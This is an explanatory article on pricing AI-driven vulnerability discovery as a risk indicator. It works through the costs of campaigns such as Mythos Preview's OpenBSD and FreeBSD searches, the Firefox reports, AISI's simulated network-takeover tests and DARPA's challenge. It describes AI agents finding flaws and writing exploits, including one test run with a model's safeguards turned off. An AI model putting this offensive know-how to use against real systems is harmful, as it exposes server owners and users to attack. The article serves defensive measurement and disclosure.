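# The dollar cost of finding a software vulnerability with AI, as a measure of risk

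## What is being counted, and why put a price on it?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security, for example to crash a server, read private files or take over a machine. People have looked for these flaws for decades by reading code and using automated tools. In 2026 AI models began finding them in large numbers, including in operating systems and browsers that specialists had already searched, and some of the companies that make the models published what the searches cost. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, ran one such search with Mythos Preview, its strongest model that April, and described it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). A thousand attempts on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several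 dozen findings, the worst of which had been in the code for 27 years.

Dividing a sum like that by the number of findings gives a cost of some hundreds of dollars each. If that cost keeps falling, more people will be able to afford to search, including some criminals. So perhaps dollars per finding should replace the success rate as the main measure of AI's ability to find vulnerabilities, and someone should track it as a warning sign. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what counts as a "finding".

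### How an agent searches code

The searcher is a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, assigns its work and filters its output. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold that put the target program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. They gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug (a file of constants gets a 1, a file that parses raw data from the internet a 5). Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy read code, guessed where a bug might be and ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it gave up or wrote a report with steps to reproduce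 the failure. A final copy of the model read each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

A run is one attempt to find a vulnerability, from its start until it succeeds or is cut off. A campaign is all the runs against a target, including the failures. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives Anthropic's list price for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody can know in advance which run will succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw should include the other runs too.

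How much checking a report needs depends on the kind of flaw. When a program reads or writes outside its proper memory, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects the error as it happens, which makes checking nearly automatic. Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives of that kind in their FFmpeg search. But a login page that lets the wrong person in does not crash, so somebody has to work out what the code was supposed to do.

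### One flaw, from suspicion to installed patch

CVE-2026-4747 is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many servers. It is in the code that checks certain requests to NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The code copied part of each incoming message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit, and an attacker could use the overflow to take control of the machine.

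Mythos Preview found a suspected vulnerability after scanning hundreds of files for several hours. At that point, the result was a candidate report that nobody had yet confirmed, and producing it had used some tokens.

Nicholas Carlini then reproduced the attack on a fresh machine and emailed FreeBSD. In the email, which Anthropic later published in *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), Carlini said that an AI model had found the bug but that he had validated it himself. He was "like 99% sure I'm right" but uneasy, because such a plain error looked like something people would have caught years ago. FreeBSD acknowledged the report the same day, 19 March 2026. The bug was now a validated finding, which means a distinct vulnerability that someone has reproduced or the software's maintainer has confirmed. Getting to that point took an expert's working hours as well as tokens, and the AI provider's bill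 covers only the tokens.

An exploit is a further product, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. Carlini and colleagues had asked the model to write exploits so that they could rank its findings, and for this flaw it wrote one without human help. The attempt taught them something about severity. From the source code alone they might have assumed that a standard protection would block the attack, and it turned out not to apply to this piece of code. Plenty of flaws stop short of this stage. In Linux the same model found memory errors, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network, and after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them, because other layers of defence stood in the way. (It did better at attacks by someone who already has an account on the machine, often by chaining several flaws together.)

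The fix, *rpcsec_gss* by the developer markj (2026), dates from 24 March. A second developer reviewed it, and the project committed it two days later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) shows that FreeBSD reserved the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, on 24 March and published the entry on the 26th. Publication also tells attackers where to look. Before 19 March the flaw had been a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker did not know of it and no fix existed. After 26 March anyone could start from the advisory. The security firm Calif did so three days later, as it recounts in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026). With occasional guidance from a person, Claude produced a working exploit in about eight hours, roughly four of them the model's own working time. That time does not include finding the flaw, because Anthropic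 had already paid for the search.

None of this protected a server until its owner installed the patch. The advisory from FreeBSD (2026) offered no workaround, so each owner had to update and restart. Some could not update. In the forum thread *Vuln in FreeBSD NFS*, a user of TrueNAS CORE, a discontinued storage product built on FreeBSD 13.0 and 13.3, noted that the fix existed only for version 13.5 and later. Even where a patch exists, owners are often slow to install it. CyberScoop reports figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which studied more than 13,000 organizations and the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. In 2025 the organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had grown from 32 days to 43.

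### The same campaign, counted six ways

Anthropic keeps a public tally of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read. The 2 November 2026 version (Anthropic, 2026) has a separate count for each stage, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the terms.

| Stage | Findings | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspicion, before any checking |
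| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | The part of the pile that human reviewers have reached |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also duplicates, and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these went out without the outside check |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Any report that drew a response |
| Patched | 629 | Released fixes, whether or not anyone has installed them |

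Dividing the total cost by the first row gives a figure sixty times smaller than dividing it by the last. Much of that gap comes from reports still waiting for human review, which Anthropic describes as the slowest step. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the reports they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because critical and high-severity reports are reviewed first.

Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gave selected companies early use of Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the numbers odd. Almost nothing had been patched, and he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The patched share has since risen a little. A post on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) preserves the tally for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of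 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%. By November the share was about 12%. Schneier's objection about withheld details still has force. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only once its disclosure window closes, so for most of the 5,087 findings outsiders have only a coded fingerprint and a severity label.

### Cost, price and value

People were finding and buying vulnerabilities long before language models. Fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures, made some kinds of flaw much cheaper to find, especially memory errors. Software makers pay bug bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2024 one broker, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for a zero-day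 attack on the iPhone.

These numbers are amounts of different kinds, so comparing them with a few hundred dollars of tokens doesn't by itself show that anything has collapsed. *Cost* is what a producer spends to make something, such as a fuzzing budget or a token bill. *Price* is what a buyer pays, as in a bounty or a broker's offer. *Value* is what the holder gains by using the thing or, for a defender, the loss that a fix prevents.

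Pesoli and colleagues base their analysis on the difference between the first two. They argue that the price of a finding depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity and exclusivity, its legal risk, and the available substitutes. The cost of production limits supply but does not by itself set the price. Crowdfense's millions were for exclusive, working access to a hardened phone, which is many steps beyond a candidate report.

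A vulnerability's value can change while the cost of finding it stays the same. The FreeBSD flaw was worth most to an attacker while nobody else knew of it, less after 26 March, and less still each time an owner updated a server. Cheaper ways in also limit its value, since an attacker who can open the same server with a stolen password has little reason to pay much for an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues think this kind of substitution explains why zero-days turn up so rarely in ordinary break-ins.

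### What a risk indicator is

Banks and other large firms track key risk indicators, numbers meant to warn them of trouble. TechTarget's *What is a key risk indicator (KRI) and why is it important?* defines one as a measure of how likely an event's combined probability and consequences are to exceed what the organization is willing to accept. A performance indicator, by contrast, tracks progress toward a goal. Financial firms typically maintain several hundred to a few thousand risk indicators and compare them with internal limits, according to the glossary entry *Key risk indicators (KRIs)*. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies the practice to AI developers. Its main indicator is what a model can do, and each indicator has a threshold precise enough to trigger a safeguard. The framework also calls for developers to monitor changes outside the company, such as growing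 use of language models in cybercrime.

A risk indicator is a number that someone measures repeatedly in the same way, and changes in it should affect a decision. Keeping the measurement consistent is harder than it sounds. Between October and November 2026, three of Anthropic's totals fell, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic had found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, along with some reports it had withdrawn. Dividing dollars spent by reported flaws would therefore have shown a jump in the cost per flaw, even if searching had become no more expensive.

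Cost is useful because people can compare it with their budgets. A figure such as "$20,000 for a thousand runs" can help someone decide whether to attempt an attack, or help a volunteer project decide whether it can afford to search its own code first. A 60% success rate on some test means little to either of them. Cost can also be available early, since the bill for a campaign is known when the campaign ends. Disclosure takes longer. By convention, finders wait 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. For that reason, Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator of what its models can do.

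The main doubt about this measure concerns the number of vulnerabilities by which the cost is divided. Besides the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major online service, in a campaign that cost roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues believe the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, whereas the FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker full control of the machine. Each counts as one finding, so the average cost could fall by half because a model had become very good at finding flaws like the one in FFmpeg, with almost no benefit to attackers. Most catalogued flaws may be of little use to attackers. Pesoli and colleagues cite data from the security company VulnCheck in which only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued for 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of that year.

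A separate cost for each severity level would help if the levels are reliable, and there is some evidence that they are. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But severity is a judgement about a flaw in general, and whether an attacker can use the flaw depends on the target. Even the people who fixed CVE-2026-4747 described it differently. markj wrote that a user who had not logged in could take over the machine, while the impact section of FreeBSD's advisory specified an authenticated user. The attack on FreeBSD's core also worked only where the owner had loaded an optional module, so this "high" severity flaw gave attackers no way into any other FreeBSD server.

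## How is the cost of a finding calculated?

A campaign's bill becomes a cost per finding only once somebody has chosen which expenses to add up and which results to divide them by. Pesoli and colleagues proposed a set of formulas for this in May 2026. They split the total cost of a campaign into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

| Part | What the money pays for | How to estimate it |
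|---|---|---|
| C_G, generation | Producing candidate reports | q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools |
| C_V, validation | Reproducing the reports and removing duplicates | N_c × h_v × w_v |
| C_I, impact | Showing what an attacker could do with the flaw | N_s × h_i × w_i |
| C_R, remediation | Preparing a patch, its tests and an explanation for reviewers | N_s × h_r × w_r |
| C_T, triage | The recipient's work of ranking, reviewing and shipping the fix | N_s × h_t × w_t |

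In the first row, q is the number of runs, T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens the model reads and writes per run, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token read and written. C_tools covers the search's other costs, such as the machines that build and run the target. The other four rows cover the cost of people's working time. N_c is the number of candidate reports, and N_s is the number that turn out to be real vulnerabilities. Each h is the hours one item takes, and each w is the full hourly cost of the person who does the work. The subscript on h or w marks the stage, so h_v is the hours of validation per report and h_t is the hours of triage per vulnerability.

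Two fractions link the counts. The share of candidates that are real vulnerabilities is π_s, so N_s = N_c × π_s. The share of those that an attacker could exploit, given stated assumptions about who the attacker is and what access they have, is π_e. The three costs are then:

Cost per validated finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s)

Cost per exploitable finding = (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N_c × π_s × π_e)

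Cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 on tokens and $10,000 on checking, and half of its 100 candidates are real. Each validated finding has cost $400. If another $5,000 of work shows that one in ten of those is exploitable, the cost per exploitable finding is $25,000 divided by five, or $5,000. If instead the defenders spend $20,000 on writing and shipping patches, each fix costs $800. (C_I drops out of the third formula because a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone having proved that an attack works.)

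The third formula divides by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, which amounts to assuming that all of them get fixed. But by November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so dividing the same sum by the number of released fixes would give a figure about eight times as high.

The first formula becomes more informative after a little algebra. Validation cost grows with the number of candidates, so N_c cancels out of that part:

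Cost per validated finding = C_G / N_s + (h_v × w_v) / π_s

Token prices affect only the first term. The second term is the cost of checking one report divided by the share of reports that hold up, and it would remain if tokens were free. It nearly disappears for memory errors, where AddressSanitizer brings h_v close to zero, but not for flaws in a program's logic. A cheaper model can make findings more expensive if fewer of its reports hold up, a possibility that Pesoli and colleagues raise about free downloadable models. If that share falls by half, the checking cost per finding doubles.

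### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues reported that the whole OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 and that the run that found the worst flaw cost under $50. Readers could easily take either figure as the price of a bug, and according to Pesoli and colleagues, "$20,000 bug" became a common shorthand.

The $50 figure applies only in hindsight. The average run cost under $20, so someone starting fresh with $50 could buy two or three runs, each on a different file, and would most likely miss the flaw. To find it for $50, they would already have to know which file to open, and most of the other $19,950 or so was spent finding that out. For much the same reason, Pesoli and colleagues discount tests in which a model rediscovers a known vulnerability. Once a person has pointed the model at the right part of the code, the search is mostly over, and the cost of the remaining work is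 a poor guide to the cost of an unguided campaign.

The $20,000 figure has the opposite fault, since it charges the whole campaign to one flaw and treats the others as free. It would be a reasonable number for a buyer who wanted that flaw and no other. Even then it rests on a single success. If every run had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a complete repeat of the campaign would miss it 37% of the time. (The real chances were surely unequal, because the runs looked at different files.)

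For the cost per finding, the whole bill has to go over all the findings. Pesoli and colleagues read the reported "several dozen" findings as somewhere between 24 and 48:

$20,000 / 24 = $833

$20,000 / 48 = $417

Both figures are upper bounds for their assumed count, because the total was under $20,000. They bound the cost of a *reported* finding, which is C_G divided by the number of findings the scaffold output at the end. Carlini and colleagues did not publish how many of the several dozen findings were duplicates or trivial, or how many hours people spent checking them. If checking ruled out a third, the two figures would rise to $1,250 and $625, excluding the cost of the checking itself.

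The cost per exploitable finding is even harder to calculate. The most critical flaw the campaign found lets an attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. That is serious for whoever runs the machine, but it doesn't give the attacker control of it. Someone who wanted to take over machines may therefore have gained nothing for the $20,000. In that case π_e is zero and the formula gives no figure, so we know only that the cost is more than the $20,000 already spent.

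### 112 reports on Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic on an earlier search that used the older model Claude Opus 4.6. The model went through nearly 6,000 C++ files in two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 distinct reports.

The search went much faster than the checking. Claude reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. One Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, two more validated it, and by the time they had filed the report, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each item. Mozilla's engineers validated the findings and fixed them, according to the company's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. Mozilla therefore paid a good part of C_V through its engineers' salaries, and Anthropic's figures don't include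 that part.

Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were true positives. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla issued CVEs for only 22 of them and rated 14 as high severity; the other 90 or so were crashes and logic errors with no bearing on security. Both accounts can be right, because Carlini and colleagues were counting real errors and Mozilla was deciding whether an attacker could exploit them. The success rate is 100% if success means a real error, 19.6% if it means a CVE, and 12.5% if it means a high-severity vulnerability.

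Anthropic did not publish what the search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues tried a range of $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and scaffold. They added human checking at half an hour to two hours per report and $100 to $250 per hour, which comes to $5,600 to $56,000 for the 112 reports. The table divides those sums by each of the three counts.

| Divided by | Search | Human checking | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
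| 112 reports | $45–$179 | $50–$500 | $95–$679 |
| 22 accepted vulnerabilities | $227–$909 | $255–$2,545 | $482–$3,455 |
| 14 high-severity vulnerabilities | $357–$1,429 | $400–$4,000 | $757–$5,429 |

Pesoli and colleagues stress that these figures are worked out from assumptions, not measured. The one rough check on the search column comes from Anthropic, which also had the model try to write exploits for these flaws. Each crude success in a weakened test browser cost about $2,000, and Anthropic put the cost of finding a vulnerability at an order of magnitude less. If that means exactly a tenth, the search cost about $200 per vulnerability, or $4,400 for all 22, just below the bottom of the assumed range. "An order of magnitude" is a loose phrase, but it suggests that the low end is nearer the truth.

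If so, checking cost more than searching even on the most favourable assumptions in the table. The $255 to $2,545 is also the floor from the rearranged formula, which divides the $50 to $500 cost of checking a report by the 19.6% of reports that Mozilla accepted. Better filtering before submission would have lowered that floor, but cheaper tokens would not. Filtering also matters to the recipient because, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a plausible but wrong report costs little to produce and takes a long time to answer.

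### List price and actual price

Outsiders have misestimated C_G by a factor of about thirty, even though providers publish their prices.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a test around a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An agent that already has a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps to take over all of it. The builders planted the network's vulnerabilities, so the test is an attack exercise rather than a search for unknown flaws. But the runs are long, with a limit of 100 million tokens each, so they are a useful check on what heavy model use costs.

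Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs in April. The blogger Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. Mythos Preview's list price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, later found that Breunig had charged all 100 million tokens in each attempt at the higher rate, as if the model had written all of them.

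AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run cost the institute roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, or about $0.85 per million tokens. The list price of Opus 4.6 is $5 per million input tokens, so at that rate the run would have cost $500 even if the model had written nothing.

Caching is the most likely reason for the gap. An agent works in many small steps, and at each step the scaffold usually sends the model the history of the run so far, so the provider has already processed most of the tokens the model receives. Providers store that work and charge less for reusing it. AISI compares models at advertised prices, so it may not have received any special discount. Those prices include cheaper rates for reused work, which are easy to miss when looking only at the two main prices. Pesoli and colleagues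 also list discounts for batched work, and surcharges for faster service or for keeping data in a particular country.

Crosley multiplied the $85 by five, because Mythos Preview's list price is five times as high, and got a few hundred dollars per run. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, started from a similar Opus cost, allowed for the extra tokens needed for the later steps, and got about $880. The expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs at a task divided by the number of successful runs, so at a given success rate it is proportional to the cost per run. If three runs in ten succeed, it is about $41,700 at Breunig's price, $2,900 at Bowley's, and $1,400 at Crosley's.

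AISI's other figures are in line with the low estimates. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. The newest figures are for a harder simulated network, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into with its safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $50 for the quickest. All twelve runs succeeded, so there was no cost of failed runs to add.

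The cost also depends on the token limit testers set for each run. AISI found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the limit rises, because runs that stop too early waste money, and later rises again as runs that won't succeed continue for longer. Two testers using the same model at the same prices can therefore publish different costs if they set different limits. AISI recommends calculating the cost at several limits and looking for the lowest.

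The cost of a finding also depends on token prices, which change. Crosley notes that Anthropic lists the later Mythos 5 and 5.1 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% below Mythos Preview. If the OpenBSD total reflected list prices, the same thousand runs with the same number of tokens would now cost under $8,000, and the cost per finding would have dropped by 60% without any improvement in the model's ability to find flaws. Such a drop still increases risk, because an attacker can do more with the same budget. Telling price cuts apart from gains in ability requires token counts as well as dollar costs.

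The cost also depends on whose price is used. A laboratory running its own model on its own machines pays less than a customer would. A volunteer project that searches its code with donated credits pays nothing, but an attacker who repeated the search would pay full price. For a measure of risk, it makes sense to price all tokens at what an outside customer would pay. That price is harder to determine for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it based these figures on the developers' advertised prices even though it had run the models through other providers. Neither model completed the network attack, so these are the costs of attempts. People who run such a model themselves pay for hardware, engineering and maintenance instead of tokens.

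### Costs that never reach the bill

The five-part formula has no term for the salary of whoever builds the scaffold. C_tools covers machines and storage. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for experts, a month of engineering costs $16,000 to $40,000, which could be twice the OpenBSD bill. The cost per campaign is small if the scaffold is used for fifty campaigns, and Anthropic's was simple and had been used before. For its later work on Firefox, however, Mozilla connected the model to its existing fuzzing infrastructure and to systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and testing patches, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Counting only the cost of tokens would attribute the results of that engineering to the model.

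Engineers can also do part of the search when they build the scaffold. If they know that a program tends to have one kind of memory error, they can build tools that look specifically for it, which will lower the cost per finding. The cost may not fall at all for another program, or for flaws in the program's logic, which seldom follow a reusable pattern.

Published costs can also be too low because searches that find nothing are written up far less often than successful ones. Pesoli and colleagues observe that most published figures come from well-funded organizations with good reason to announce successes. Suppose a company spends $20,000 on each of five targets, finds 40 vulnerabilities in one and none in the others, and publishes only the successful campaign. The announced cost is $500 per finding, but the true cost is $2,500. This repeats the $50 mistake, with whole campaigns instead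 of runs. The size of the effect is unknown because estimating it would require data from the unpublished failures.

### What a campaign should disclose

Pesoli and colleagues propose sixteen fields that any report on such a search should include at a minimum. The table groups these fields and lists beside them what is public about the two campaigns.

| Group | Fields | OpenBSD | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
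| Search | Number of runs and cost of failed ones; compute, model and tool spending; scaffold engineering; time to first useful finding | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 files, first flaw after 20 minutes; no cost |
| Volume | Raw candidates; candidates without duplicates; reports submitted | "Several dozen" findings | 112 reports submitted |
| Quality | Accepted findings; reports reviewed per accepted finding; severity; exploitability; supporting evidence | Worst flaw is a remote crash | 22 accepted, 14 of high severity; 5.1 reports per accepted finding |
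| Human work | Hours of validation; hours of impact assessment; hours of maintainer review | None published | None published |
| Repair | Status of patches and tests | Worst flaw patched | Most issues fixed in Firefox 148 |

Calculating a cost per validated finding requires assumptions for both OpenBSD and Firefox, because the count of confirmed vulnerabilities is missing for OpenBSD and the cost is missing for Firefox. Developers could easily publish the missing hours as totals for a whole campaign, without revealing how to exploit an unpatched flaw.

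## What has finding vulnerabilities with AI cost so far?

Published costs range from about $2 for a flaw in a web application to about $100,000 for one attack on a cryptographic scheme. The campaigns differed in their targets, the expenses they included and what they counted as a finding, so the figures need some explanation before anyone compares them.

### 2024: exploits for flaws already described

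*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) reported the oldest of these figures, $8.80 per exploit. The researchers wrote a 91-line agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it on 15 known vulnerabilities in websites, container software and Python packages. An average run cost $3.52 in tokens, nearly all of it for reading web pages and terminal output. The researchers checked each attack by hand and found that 40% had worked, so the expected cost per success was $3.52 divided by 0.4, or $8.80.

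The agent was given the public CVE description of each flaw, so it did not have to search for the flaws. With five tries per flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15. The 75 runs cost $264, or about $20 per flaw exploited. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one flaw. It took roughly as many steps, so that one success cost about $264.

Some of that difference comes from the difficulty of exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Even without a description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, at about $53 each, but exploited only one of them. That $53 is the experiment's closest figure to the cost of finding a vulnerability, though the researchers had chosen targets they knew to be vulnerable. The other nine models they tested, including GPT-3.5, exploited nothing even with the descriptions.

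### August 2025: DARPA's $152

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 with a contest between seven autonomous systems. The systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source programs for vulnerabilities the organizers had planted and trying to patch what they found. The programs were real, so the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task.

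The advertised figure is the cost per task, and finding a vulnerability is only one kind of task. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme manager, Carney, listed four kinds of success: an input that proves a flaw by making the program fail, a patch, a verdict on another tool's report, and a "bundle" that links these together. Carney also reported that the teams together spent $359,000 on cloud machines and language models and found 54 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones. That is $4,986 per distinct vulnerability, about 33 times the advertised figure.

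Most of the teams found many of the same flaws, and each flaw could count several times for each team. If all seven teams proved, patched and bundled the same flaw, the count included 21 successes for a single vulnerability.

That still doesn't account for the whole gap. If $152 is the full $359,000 divided by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 successes, which the scoreboard seems to rule out. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that a proof earned at least one point, a patch at least three and a verdict at least half a point. The seven teams scored a total of 365 points for proofs, 534 for patches and 37 for verdicts, so there were at most 365 proofs, 178 patches and 73 verdicts. Even if each of those had its own bundle, the total would be only about 1,230.

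The $152 probably leaves out part of the spending, though the count may instead have included repeat submissions that earned no points. The teams spent $82,000 on language models, which at $152 per success gives about 540 successes, a number that fits the scores. If so, the 33-fold gap arises because total spending was 4.4 times the spending on models, and there were about 7.5 successes for each distinct vulnerability.

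Of the roughly $5,000 spent per vulnerability, about $1,140 went to models and the other $3,850 to machines. The systems combined language models with a lot of conventional fuzzing, which needs machines more than tokens.

Even the $5,000 figure is hard to apply to other searches. The spending also covered patches for 43 of the planted flaws and 11 real ones, and it covered seven overlapping searches where a defender would normally run one. On the other hand, the organizers made the search easier by supplying harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the code under test, and by confining the flaws to a recent code change in 32 of the 48 scored challenges. If only the 18 real vulnerabilities are counted, the bill comes to almost $20,000 each. The bill also excludes the two years that teams spent building their systems, for which the top three won $8.5 million in prizes.

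The planted flaws did give DARPA something that ordinary campaigns lack, which is a count of what the systems missed. They found 54 of 63, or 86%. (DARPA first announced that there were 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.)

### August 2025: ten web applications

The same month, David and Gervais (2025) reported a far lower cost in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*. Their system, MAPTA, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. One agent planned the attack, others carried it out inside an isolated copy of the application, and a validation agent ran each proposed exploit to see whether it worked. Given the source code of ten popular open-source web applications, MAPTA reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity.

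The search cost an average of $3.67 per application and $36.75 for all ten, or $1.93 per finding. Unlike many published figures, the total includes applications where the search found nothing, but it covers only tokens. The findings were checked automatically, and David and Gervais warn that they cannot rule out false positives, particularly where checking a finding requires knowing what the application was meant to do. When they wrote, ten of the findings were under review for CVE numbers. Counting only those, the cost is $3.68 each.

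Several of the flaws were simple mistakes. One application sent its secret keys to every visitor's browser, and another generated secret keys with a random-number function unsuitable for the purpose. The system found no flaws in Grafana and Gitea, two widely used programs on the list, but it stopped after spending $1.73 on Grafana and less than $2 on Gitea. The experiment therefore does not show how much it would cost to find a flaw in Grafana.

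David and Gervais also published their token counts for 104 practice challenges. About 94% of the tokens the model read came from the cache, at a tenth of the normal price. The whole set cost $21.38 and would have cost about $78 without caching.

### Spring 2026: fuzzed libraries and WordPress plugins

By 2026 cheap searches were also finding flaws in code that fuzzers had been testing for years. *Revelio*, by Hou, Wang and colleagues, searched nine projects picked at random from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing important open-source software. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, read every file and proposed possible flaws. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to write an input that would trigger each one, and tools like AddressSanitizer confirmed the memory errors. Each search took about an hour and cost between $18 and $46, for a total of roughly $300.

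The announcement's headline figure is 19 "potential security risks", or $16 each. Manual validation confirmed 14 as security-related, or $21 each. The team requested CVE numbers for five that maintainers had confirmed, or $60 each. Even with an automatic test for memory errors, someone still had to decide which errors mattered, and the $300 doesn't include that person's time. The random choice of projects is a strength, because the team could not pick programs where it expected to do well.

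In May a group from the security firms TrendAI and CHT Security put the cost of a WordPress zero-day at $20. WordPress is software for running websites, and outside developers, many of them volunteers, have written more than a million plugins for it. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports that the group built its scaffold in three days and found more than 300 critical vulnerabilities in 72 hours of scanning. The scaffold installed each plugin and tested suspected flaws in a browser, which removed over 80% of the false positives. The researchers then verified every remaining finding by hand.

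It isn't clear what the $20 per finding covers. Three hundred findings at that price come to $6,000, and the group's dashboard logged about 222 million tokens, so the average price would be $27 per million tokens. That is more than Claude Opus 4.6's list price, even for output tokens. At the $0.85 per million that AISI paid in its network tests, the same number of tokens would cost about $190, or 63 cents per finding. The group may have used a more expensive model or included other expenses.

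Either way, finding the flaws cost less than checking them. Steven Yu, one of the TrendAI researchers, said the team took 30 to 60 minutes to check each flaw. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for experts, checking adds $50 to $250 per finding. Yu also cautioned that the $20 figure depends heavily on code quality, which varies a lot among WordPress plugins, and that the same spending might not produce the same results on other software.

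### April and June 2026: FFmpeg twice

Two campaigns searched the video library FFmpeg within a few months of each other, so they are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. In the first, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on the code several hundred times for roughly $10,000. Besides the 16-year-old flaw, the model found what they called "several other important vulnerabilities", three of which the developers had fixed by version 8.1.

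In June, *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, from the security startup depthfirst, announced that the company's agent had found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities for roughly $1,000, or about $48 each. For each one, the agent produced an input that reproduced it. Eight had CVE numbers at that point. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* later counted nine with CVE numbers and reported that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the rest as well, so these findings have outside confirmation.

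The company advertised this as a tenth of Anthropic's cost, which is true of the total bill. Nobody can calculate how much the cost per vulnerability fell, because Carlini and colleagues did not publish how many vulnerabilities they found for their $10,000. If they also found 21, the cost per vulnerability fell tenfold, from $476 to $48. If they found 60, it fell by a factor of about 3.5, and if they found five, by a factor of more than 40.

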